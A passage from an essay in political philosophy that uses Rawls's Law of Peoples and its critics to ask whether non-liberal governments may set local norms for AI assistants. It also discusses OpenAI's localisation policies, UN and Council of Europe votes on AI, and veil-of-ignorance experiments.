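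A government with a good record might still not represent a people. Allen Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples: Rules for a vanished Westphalian world*, objects that the populations of states are not peoples in Rawls's sense. He finds it plausible to have representatives of peoples choose rules for relations between states, but thinks they would choose different rules from Rawls's eight if they remembered that many states contain groups in conflict with each other and that there is a global basic structure, a set of worldwide institutions that is itself an important subject of justice. He thinks Rawls overlooked these facts, and that this explains why the law of peoples has no principles for disputes between groups within a state.

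Several of Tan's candidates illustrate the problem. Malaysia's constitution protects a special position for Malays and the indigenous peoples of Borneo, and its large Chinese and Indian minorities have often contested the resulting policies. Many of Jordan's citizens are of Palestinian origin. If two groups in such a country wanted opposite local norms on how an assistant discusses religion or history, the government would decide under the scheme, and its decision would count as the people's own.

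One could defend Rawls with Freeman's suggestion that a people needs only social cooperation under one set of institutions. Malaysia and Jordan are peoples by that test, despite their internal quarrels. But the test creates a problem for Kuwait and the UAE, where foreign workers greatly outnumber citizens. These workers build the houses, staff the hospitals and obey the laws, so they seem to take part in social cooperation. If that makes them members of the people, the government must assign them to groups and consult them, which no Gulf state does.

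Rawls's text leaves the position of migrant workers unclear. In §8.2 he requires a decent people to secure human rights for "all members of the people", but requires its laws to impose moral duties on "all persons within the people's territory". On a literal reading, a migrant worker could have the duties without the guaranteed rights. Rawls presumably did not intend this, since he calls human rights universal and says in §10.3 that they bind all societies. Still, these rights would not give migrant workers a say in local norms. A Nepali builder in Abu Dhabi who uses an assistant to understand his contract would live under norms on which nobody had consulted him.

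### Who would certify decency?

Rawls leaves readers to judge which peoples are decent, which is fine in a book but gives no guidance on who should examine actual governments. He says in §12.2 that there is no list of necessary and sufficient conditions for decency and that "differences of opinion are to be expected". Some of his criteria are also hard to check from outside. An auditor can more easily find out whether a law exists than whether the judges who apply it sincerely believe that it serves everyone.

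If decent peoples are rare, even a careful certifier will make many mistakes. Suppose fifty non-liberal governments apply and five are decent. A certifier who recognises four of the five, and wrongly passes one in five of the others, will admit four decent governments and nine that are not. A stricter certifier would wrongly admit fewer governments but would also reject more decent ones. Rawls thinks rejecting a decent government is a serious wrong, while cosmopolitans would worry more about admitting governments that are not decent.

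Liberal governments are the obvious judges of which states are decent, since they would be extending the recognition, but they also have their own reasons to favour some countries. OpenAI describes its programme of national partnerships, OpenAI for Countries, as working "in coordination with the US government". According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of a partnership with Chile, a US Commerce Department export programme supports the partnership, with the company as an "anchor partner". Chile is a democracy, so no one had to judge whether it was decent. But an export programme has commercial and strategic aims, and a government that used it to reward allies could easily judge those allies decent.

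An international body might be less partial. The nearest existing model is perhaps the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Computer Weekly reports, citing a Council spokesperson, that Gulf states were welcome at the negotiations but none took part. The drafters did not need to certify any government, because they invited governments to negotiate on stated principles and let each decide whether to come. This avoids insulting anyone, but it leaves out the governments whose agreement a Rawlsian most wants, and a government could attend without meeting any standard at home.

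A body with decent members would face another problem, because existing members would have to judge applicants. A government with its own consultation hierarchy might understand an applicant's institutions better than Norway could, but it would also have an interest in a lenient standard. Rawls thinks offering members incentives to become more liberal would cause serious conflict within an ideal United Nations, and a yearly vote on which members were still decent would probably cause even more conflict.

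Companies now make many of the practical decisions, but they are badly placed to judge a country's whole political system. OpenAI seems not to want so large a role. It says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It was referring to instructions from users and developers, but the worry applies even more strongly to certifying countries.

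Companies also have money at stake. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by OpenAI's Emirati partner G42, bought OpenAI shares in 2025. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) describes later agreements in Abu Dhabi, including some for the public sector, and says that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. These financial ties are a good reason not to let OpenAI decide whether the UAE is decent, though they don't show that investors influence how its models answer questions.

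A company can accept or reject a local norm without settling that question. A benevolent absolutism may set local norms too, so the company only has to judge whether the norm violates a human right. Companies already make this much narrower judgement about a single rule and its effects on users. An international body would still have to determine who gets an equal voice in setting universal norms.

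### What OpenAI will and will not adapt

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how it intends its models to behave, begins with "red-line principles". Some apply to every use of the models, and others apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how these principles apply to versions adapted for a particular country. The table combines the two documents.

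| Commitment | Public ChatGPT | Versions run by outside developers and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not serve persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or the erosion of civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts | Binding, with an exception in the *Model Spec* for legal compliance | Encouraged |
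| Users learn when legal requirements have removed something, what type of information it was and why | Binding | Encouraged |

The *Model Spec* says that localisation should never override its main principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The later post states the commitment without this exception, but then explains how ChatGPT will mark content that the law requires it to omit. Together, the documents suggest that a government can't get a more flattering account of its record by appealing to local taste, but might get an omission by passing a law. In a hypothetical example from Albergotti, a user asks about gay rights and ChatGPT replies that the request violates the country's law.

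For the Muslim user in Kazanistan who wants arguments for leaving Islam, this policy would be better than the silent refusals that the audits found. He wouldn't get the arguments, but he would know that the law had removed them and could look elsewhere. The woman with the petition might benefit more. Rawls's list of human rights doesn't include a right of assembly, but OpenAI promises not to let its models erode participation in civic processes. A rule that stopped the assistant from helping with any lawful petition could plausibly break that promise. That red line may therefore protect her more than Rawls's list does, although OpenAI decides what it means and she cannot appeal.

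The UAE government's own version, which the UAE reportedly hopes will reflect the monarchy's positions, is harder to classify. If OpenAI treats it as an organisation's product and not as public ChatGPT, OpenAI would encourage but not require the commitment on the balance of facts. The ban on large-scale manipulation would still apply. A civil servant who knows she is using the government's assistant may not feel manipulated by its opinions, but a citizen who receives a letter it drafted might not know where the opinions in it came from.

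OpenAI gives two reasons for being less strict with outside developers. It expects developers who impose excessive restrictions to lose customers in an open market, and it says users can always turn to OpenAI's own consumer products for a transparent experience. Both reasons depend on users being able to choose another service, but a government can block the alternatives, and a person who needs a permit from a ministry can't apply for it elsewhere.

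These are statements of policy, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. An anonymous chief executive of a political consultancy, who is outside the project, predicted to Computer Weekly that OpenAI would adjust its model to the UAE government's requirements and that any existing restriction on free speech would apply to it too. This could happen even if OpenAI keeps its promise to disclose omissions, because the promise limits how a restriction works but does not prevent it.

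Most country partnerships seem to involve nothing so contentious. Singapore, one of Tan's candidates, signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills in Singapore*, the agreement includes a laboratory for applying AI in public services, finance and healthcare, training for engineers, and access to AI tools for citizens. Liberals can approve of this without a theory of toleration, but they need one when a government wants the company to build in a restriction they consider unjust.

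### Is refusal a sanction?

When Kazanistan asks a foreign developer for a model that will not criticise Islam, it is asking the developer's engineers to apply its law, which goes beyond asking for freedom from sanctions. According to the *Model Spec*, only OpenAI can issue "system" level instructions in public ChatGPT, and users cannot override them. OpenAI would therefore have to write any restriction of that kind that Kazanistan wanted.

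Liberal peoples can respect a law without helping to carry it out. A Norwegian architect who declines to design a court with a separate entrance for non-Muslims doesn't interfere with Kazanistan's legal system. Rawls's duty of assistance does not apply, because a decent people already has decent institutions. None of his eight principles entitles a decent people to other people's labour for its religious priorities.

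The developer is also a private party. Rawls allows private parties to raise money for reform of a decent people, and declining a contract is a much less deliberate attempt to change that people. It would be strange if citizens could fund a campaign against Kazanistan's rule on high office but a company had to train its assistant to defend the rule.

There are two good objections to treating refusal as simply a private liberty. The first is that refusal may not be very private. OpenAI says that only a few countries are in a position to develop frontier models themselves and that governments increasingly see AI as critical infrastructure, comparable to electricity. If the few companies that sell such models all refused a country, the effect could resemble an embargo. If their governments had arranged the refusals, it would be an embargo, and the companies' close ties to export programmes would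 make this hard to rule out. In §7.1 Rawls describes sanctions as measures "to make a people change its ways", so to tell whether a refusal was a sanction, one would have to know who decided on it and what it was for.

Tan would raise the other objection, from the opposite side. Rawls lets private citizens criticise decent peoples, but Tan argues that this is beside the point because the dispute is about the background institutions within which citizens act. For AI, leaving refusal to each company's conscience likewise avoids the main question, which is what the law should allow companies to sell abroad. If a careful developer refuses to build a censoring assistant and a less careful one accepts, the user in Kazanistan still gets the censoring assistant, and the first developer has only avoided taking part. A cosmopolitan would want liberal governments to forbid both companies from building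 it.

A law that targeted Kazanistan in order to change its constitution would clearly be a sanction. A general law against companies building hidden political censorship for any client, foreign or domestic, is different because it regulates a liberal people's own companies by that people's own standards, much as a country might forbid its firms to use forced labour anywhere. It would affect Kazanistan, but also any liberal government that made the same request. A Rawlsian could probably accept this law if it allowed restrictions that users could see, but would have more trouble with a law against every restriction based on religion, since in practice it would apply mainly to non-liberal peoples.

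Equal treatment also matters. Suppose a company removes content that is illegal in Germany, such as Nazi propaganda, but refuses to apply any of Kazanistan's speech laws. Kazanistan's rulers could reasonably ask why Germany's history justifies a restriction and their religion does not. The company can answer that the German law protects people who were once persecuted, while Kazanistan's law protects the dominant faith. This seems a good reason to refuse a ban on satire of Islam, but it would not justify refusing a law that protects Kazanistan's Christians from abuse.

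The distinction between refusing to help and punishing someone also becomes less useful if Kazanistan's law forbids assistants without the restriction, because the developer then has to build the restriction or leave the country. If it leaves, the non-Muslim woman loses an assistant that could have helped her with everything else, from medical questions to her objection to the rule on high office. If it stays, it helps withhold information from her neighbour. Pogge argues that people bear more responsibility for harms they help to inflict than for harms they fail to prevent, which is a reason to leave. But a company that ignores the woman's loss to avoid complicity has not taken her interests seriously.

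A reasonable policy might distinguish restrictions by how they affect the user. The developer could accept a visible refusal to write religious satire, because the user knows about it and can write the satire himself. It should refuse to falsify facts, report people who ask about other religions, or stop dissenters from reaching their representatives. The last two would threaten protections that even a decent people must provide, so the developer could refuse them without disrespecting such a people. Falsifying facts does not clearly violate anything on Rawls's list. But a decent people's officials owe dissenters honest replies, so they would have little ground to object if a foreign company refused to deceive those dissenters for them.

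### Exporting a model as it is

A developer that sells everyone the same model may still be taking sides. The Decoder describes AI models as cultural products as much as technical tools, and the comparisons of models from different regions support that description. A model developed mostly by liberal engineers for liberal customers will reflect their outlook when it discusses marriage, blasphemy or a parent's authority. A devout family in Kazanistan could find the untailored assistant foreign and opinionated.

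Tan would not mind this, since he lists what the political scientist Joseph Nye calls "soft power" among the peaceful means of encouraging liberal reform. Soft power includes education, intellectual exchange and the spread of culture. An untailored assistant could be a very effective form of it, since it would answer millions of private questions in the users' own language. Rawls does not forbid cultural influence either. Unlike sanctions and force, which threaten a people with a loss, a foreign book or assistant adds something that people may ignore.

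But an assistant's influence is harder to ignore than a foreign book's. A reader chooses a book knowing roughly whose it is, while someone who asks for help with a letter to her father-in-law may not notice that the answer assumes a particular view of the family. The assistant may also replace local sources that had a different view. If schools and clinics in Kazanistan came to rely on it, the people's own public culture could change without anyone having argued for it. Rawls thinks it is good for people to take part in their public culture, so a defender of decent peoples has some reason to worry about such a change even without coercion.

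Exporting the model unchanged therefore influences Kazanistan, but it falls well short of intervention as long as Kazanistan can decline the model or build something else. Developers can reduce the unwanted part of this influence by adapting the language, school curriculum and examples the model uses, without hiding anything. Albergotti reports that OpenAI makes such changes by training an existing model further, because building a new one for each country would cost too much.

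Kazanistan's government could download an open-weight model and add the restrictions itself. The developer would then have supplied only a general tool, like a printing press, and the rulers would be responsible for how they used it. The rulers would also have less control over everyone else. Albergotti points out that open models are becoming small enough to run on smartphones, and that dissidents could spread their own versions.

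## Whether stronger individual rights would repair the scheme

Peoples could stop every company from building a censoring assistant for Kazanistan by writing rights for individual users into the universal AI norms. But Kazanistan has an equal voice on those norms and could reject such rights.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal of this kind, so the four versions below apply the dispute about Rawls to a case that its participants did not consider:

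- Under Rawls's list, the universal norms only forbid local norms that violate the human rights he names.
- Peoples could add four AI rights to that list. Users could seek information through an assistant, get its help with lawful dissent, learn what a model withholds from them, and use another model.
- A full liberal list would include freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and equal political rights. Non-liberal peoples would have no equal voice on it, but nobody would force them to follow it.
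- In a global original position, representatives of individuals would choose the norms instead of representatives of peoples.

The table shows what each version would give the three users in Kazanistan.

| | Woman objecting to the rule on high office | Woman petitioning the government directly | Muslim asking for arguments against Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's list | Help with an objection that goes through her group's representatives | Nothing, unless the petition concerns a human rights violation | No punishment for asking or for leaving the faith |
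| Rawls's list with AI rights | Help with any objection that the law allows | Help if the law allows such petitions | The arguments, or a foreign model that will give them |
| Full liberal list | Help with any objection, and a claim to the office itself, but only from those who follow the norms | Help with the text and the signatures, from the same sources | The arguments, from the same sources |
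| Global original position | Probably the rights on the full liberal list, with a representative of her own in the choice | Probably the same | Probably the same, though the representatives must also think of devout users |

### What each version costs a people

Rawls's list of human rights is the easiest to accept. Liberal and decent peoples already honour it, and so does a benevolent absolutism, although its members have no vote. The list barely limits self-determination because it rules out only what a decent people wouldn't do anyway. For the same reason, it changes little for the three users.

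The full liberal list starts from Rawls's principle for a single society, set out in *A Theory of Justice* and *Political Liberalism*, that every citizen has the same basic liberties. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies Rawls's domestic principles to AI. Liberal peoples could accept the list, since they guarantee these liberties at home, and Tan would presumably welcome it. Kazanistan would lose its say over the universal norms but keep its local norms, and nobody would impose sanctions on it.

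That sounds like a small loss of self-government for Kazanistan at home, but it could grow. If the best models come from liberal countries, their governments could require developers there to follow the full list wherever they sell. Kazanistan would then have to choose between assistants it dislikes and a weaker one of its own. Its users would gain from the list only while they could reach the foreign assistants.

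Norms from a global original position could require sacrifices from liberal peoples too. The representatives might choose a worldwide rule on expression that overrode Germany's ban on Nazi propaganda, or make rich countries pay for poor users' access to the best models. Cosmopolitans could accept this, but many liberal governments probably would not. If the representatives also cared about collective self-government, as Maffettone thinks individuals may, they would leave more to local norms, and the sacrifices would be smaller.

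### Can AI rights escape the dilemma?

Decent peoples may reject norms strong enough to protect dissenters, and the norms they do accept may not answer the cosmopolitan objections. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep treating decent peoples as equals. The four AI rights look like the best solution, because they concern how people learn things and complain, and they leave the rulers in office. Whether they work depends on whether a decent people has its own reasons to accept them.

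The right to know what a model withholds would be the hardest for Kazanistan to reject. Rawls requires the officials of a decent people to defend the law's demands in public, and they can't defend a restriction that nobody knows about. He also wants members to be able to see their legal duties as part of a shared idea of the common good, which they can't do if a rule is secret. The government could still withhold criticism of Islam, as long as it didn't hide that it was doing so.

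This right has a technical limit, though. A developer can tell users about an order to remove something, but if a model has merely learned from text that the state supplied, there is no such order to disclose.

The right to get help with lawful dissent depends on who decides what is lawful. Kazanistan could outlaw petitions that bypass the representative bodies, and then the woman who distrusts the body that represents her would get no help. If the universal norms forbade such a law, they would in effect impose a liberal freedom, and a decent people could object to it for the same reasons as before. The woman who argues that every office should be open to all citizens has a similar problem, since Rawls lets a decent people require dissent to stay within its common good idea of justice.

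A narrower right might be acceptable to both sides. Rawls requires each representative body to include people who share its group's fundamental interests, so the rulers need some way to find out when a body has stopped representing its group. Peoples could agree that an assistant must always help a user report that her representatives ignored her, and tell her which official to send the report to. She would then be heard outside the usual channel, but would still have no right to collect signatures.

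Kazanistan could also accept much of the right to seek information, because a government that hid the law, public health problems or its own record would make its consultation pointless. But this reasoning doesn't cover a user who wants arguments for leaving Islam, because he isn't trying to take part in consultation. He would have to appeal to liberty of conscience, which decent peoples may provide unequally.

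He would benefit most from the right to use another model, but Kazanistan would also lose most from it, because local norms become little more than default settings if people may use any foreign model they like. Rulers who want to preserve a religious public culture have some reason to open the border and still block foreign models, since an emigrant takes his new opinions with him, while a reader stays and may share them with his neighbours. This weakens the argument that a people that must let its members emigrate has little reason to forbid the seemingly smaller step of reading a foreign assistant's answer at home. The rulers might agree to a compromise in which schools and ministries use the local assistant and adults may use others in private.

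The AI rights therefore only partly escape the dilemma. They work fairly well for people who want their government to apply its own principles better, but less well for people who reject those principles, who are Tan's main concern.

Even if Kazanistan accepted all four rights in their broadest form, Tan would still object that its non-Muslims cannot hold high office. Ending that exclusion is perhaps too much to ask of AI norms, since Kazanistan could have had the same rule before AI assistants existed. It seems fairer to ask whether AI leaves the woman with less protection than she had before. The AI rights would help a lot with that, because they would stop the government from using assistants to hide information or block objections before officials heard them.

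Pogge's complaint about representation would also remain. Kazanistan's government could later vote to weaken the AI rights, and the woman could not vote against it. Peoples could lower this risk by making acceptance of the AI rights a condition of having an equal voice, much as Rawls does with human rights. But then some governments he would call decent would lose their equal standing, which a Rawlsian has to count as a drawback.

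### What governments have accepted so far

Real non-liberal governments have voted on several texts about AI. The broadest is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

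Some of the recommendation's wording is close to the AI rights. It asks states to ensure that internet users have access to diverse viewpoints, promptly learn why a service has removed content, and can appeal. It also opposes using AI for mass surveillance. But it isn't binding. Two years later China issued its rules against politically sensitive AI content, so its government evidently did not see the recommendation as an obstacle.

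The UN General Assembly adopted two more non-binding texts in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which passed without a vote. The draft lists Jordan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among its sponsors. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the text calls on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

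That law doesn't require the same of every sponsor. Jordan has ratified the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which protects freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, but Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not. All three could therefore sponsor the same sentence even though they haven't accepted the same rights.

China led the second text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Both resolutions recall the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, including by implication the articles on expression, assembly and elections that Rawls doesn't discuss. Non-liberal governments have thus endorsed more than Rawls asks of them, which suggests that they don't regard the wording itself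 as an insult, though it doesn't show that they are ready to honour those articles.

States have been much slower to accept binding rules. The Council of Europe adopted its convention on AI in May 2024, after two years of negotiations. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. The parties must prevent anyone from using AI systems to undermine democratic institutions. Article 5 also asks them to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, which is very close to what the users in Kazanistan need.

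By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including Norway, Japan, Uruguay and the United States, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. All the signatory countries elect their governments, and none is on Tan's list of near-decent states. Only the European Union had ratified the convention. It comes into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, so it still needed four more ratifications.

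Ratification may also give users less protection than they expect. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies, which matters because companies build most assistants. Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to private actors, whereas Ukraine says it will take "other appropriate measures". Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

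Governments have so far accepted strong wording when it does not bind them, but mostly countries that already hold elections have signed binding wording. This looks like the dilemma in practice. However, treaties are slow, and even liberal countries have hardly begun to ratify this convention. Non-liberal governments may also have stayed away because its title includes "democracy". If so, they might still accept a separate agreement on, for instance, telling users what a model withholds.

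### Disputes over who makes the rules

At the UN, governments seem to argue less about dissent than about who should make rules for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

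The panel only assesses research and cannot make rules, yet the American representative objected to it "with sovereignty in mind". Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* adds that her government refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The concern about authoritarian influence resembles Tan's case for denying some governments an equal voice, while one would expect the sovereignty objection from Kazanistan. A liberal people may therefore resist universal norms to preserve its self-determination, even when those norms would protect rights it already respects.

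In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft about the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on whether 42 or 47 countries abstained. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, and that Brazil, India, Iran, Qatar and China voted for it. The draft calls for respect for human rights at every stage of work with AI. North Korea's support shows how easily a government can endorse such a phrase.

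The opponents' reasons had little to do with human rights. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union said it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the draft. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting the rules. An equal voice means less to a government that can't afford to send anyone, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue.

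A Russian diplomat also said that the draft was meant to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). That is close to a right to use another model, except that the choice would belong to the government and might not extend to its citizens. The General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

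Regime type doesn't always predict these votes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Israel joined Russia, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a 2025 resolution on military AI. Non-liberal governments have not yet voted on whether to accept a binding right for their own members to get an AI assistant's help with dissent. The evidence therefore shows that they will sign general promises, but not how many would accept the narrower AI rights.

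### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

Governments' votes are weak evidence of what individuals would choose, and nobody can convene a global original position. But researchers can ask people to choose a principle before they know how it will affect them. Laura Weidinger and her colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. Some positions had many trees and others few. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect trees for the members who started with least or collect as many as possible, which meant helping those who were already better off. Half the participants knew their own position when they chose, and the others learned it only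 afterwards. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other group members were human, although they were bots.

People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often. In the first study their odds of doing so were about nine times higher, although with only 209 people in the analysis, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to 38. In the next three studies the odds were two to five times higher. The effect held in a version where participants moved a figure around a virtual field, and in one where they knew the others were bots. In the last study the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", showed only charts of the results, and found no clear effect.

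They also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, each participant learned their new position and chose again. In the second study, some people who had originally chosen to help the worst-off would now earn more by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had originally chosen the largest harvest, about 30% kept their principle when it no longer suited them, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

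Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more to them than fear of a bad result. In the first study, by one statistical measure, mentioning fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for under 7%. This evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because participants explained their choices after making them and may have looked for a respectable reason.

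The result supports Gabriel's suggestion that a veil could help people choose principles for AI, but the experiments fall far short of a global original position. The researchers hid only the participants' position in a game. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that Rawls's veil hides far more, including people's social status, race, gender, abilities and education. The participants still knew their religion, politics and country. The researchers recruited for the first three studies only in the United Kingdom, so few of those participants can have experienced life under a government like Kazanistan's.

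They also had only two options, both about how to share out help and neither involving a right. Wanting an assistant to help the worst-off doesn't settle whether it should give a Muslim arguments against Islam, and it isn't obvious whether he or his devout neighbour is worse off in that case. Gabriel expected people behind a veil to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so a result about a tree-harvesting assistant may not apply to one that answers questions about religion or politics.

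Earlier experiments also show that the veil doesn't always favour the same principle. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, gave people moral dilemmas, including one about a self-driving car. Those who first imagined that they might be any of the people affected were more willing to save the greater number. In other experiments, people preferred maximising the total, provided everyone was guaranteed a minimum. Weidinger and her colleagues therefore recommend offering more principles and comparing cultures. They call their work a proof of concept in Nautilus.

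Two of them, Martin Chadwick and Christopher Summerfield, later helped with an experiment that did not use the veil. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had groups in the United Kingdom discuss political questions while an AI system drafted statements that the whole group might support. Participants generally preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. This method is easier to use than a veil because people can argue from their own identities. But it depends on participants feeling free to say what they think, and a dissenter in Kazanistan may not feel free to do so.

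An experiment closer to the present question would tell people they might turn out to be any of the three users or the devout neighbour, and let them choose among the four versions of the norms. If people in Muslim, Christian and secular countries made similar choices, cosmopolitans could claim with more confidence that their norms don't merely reflect liberal opinion. Rawls's defenders could still reply that real people keep their own values when they imagine being someone else.

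### What people in different countries say they want

Surveys cover far more countries than these experiments, but their questions are easier. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. About 70% thought that AI needs regulation. This is little evidence about the dilemma, because someone who wants regulation may want the government to restrain companies or may want protection from the government.

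People also differ in how much they trust their own government to regulate AI. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their country to do this effectively. Almost nine in ten Indians did, but only about one in five Greeks did, and Americans were split almost evenly. If nearly half the people in a democracy doubt that their government can set good norms for AI, giving that government an equal voice is an imperfect way to represent them too. The survey didn't cover any Gulf monarchy.

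The largest study of moral preferences about AI, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), collected almost 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Countries fell into three broad groups. In one, which included many Asian and Muslim-majority countries, people had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. Visitors chose to take part, so they were probably younger and better educated than their neighbours, and the national averages may be unrepresentative.

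For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected individual ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked with 21 language models, often on subjects where the researchers expected disagreement. Which models did best depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. A developer that adapted a model to a country's average rating could therefore still give many people there answers they disliked.

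Any national survey would pose the same problem for the women and the doubting Muslim in Kazanistan. If most people there told a pollster that AI assistants should not criticise Islam, the country's rulers could cite the result to support their local norms, and it would be some evidence that the norms were popular. But fear might keep some dissenters from answering honestly, and even an honest majority could not consent for the people who disagreed.
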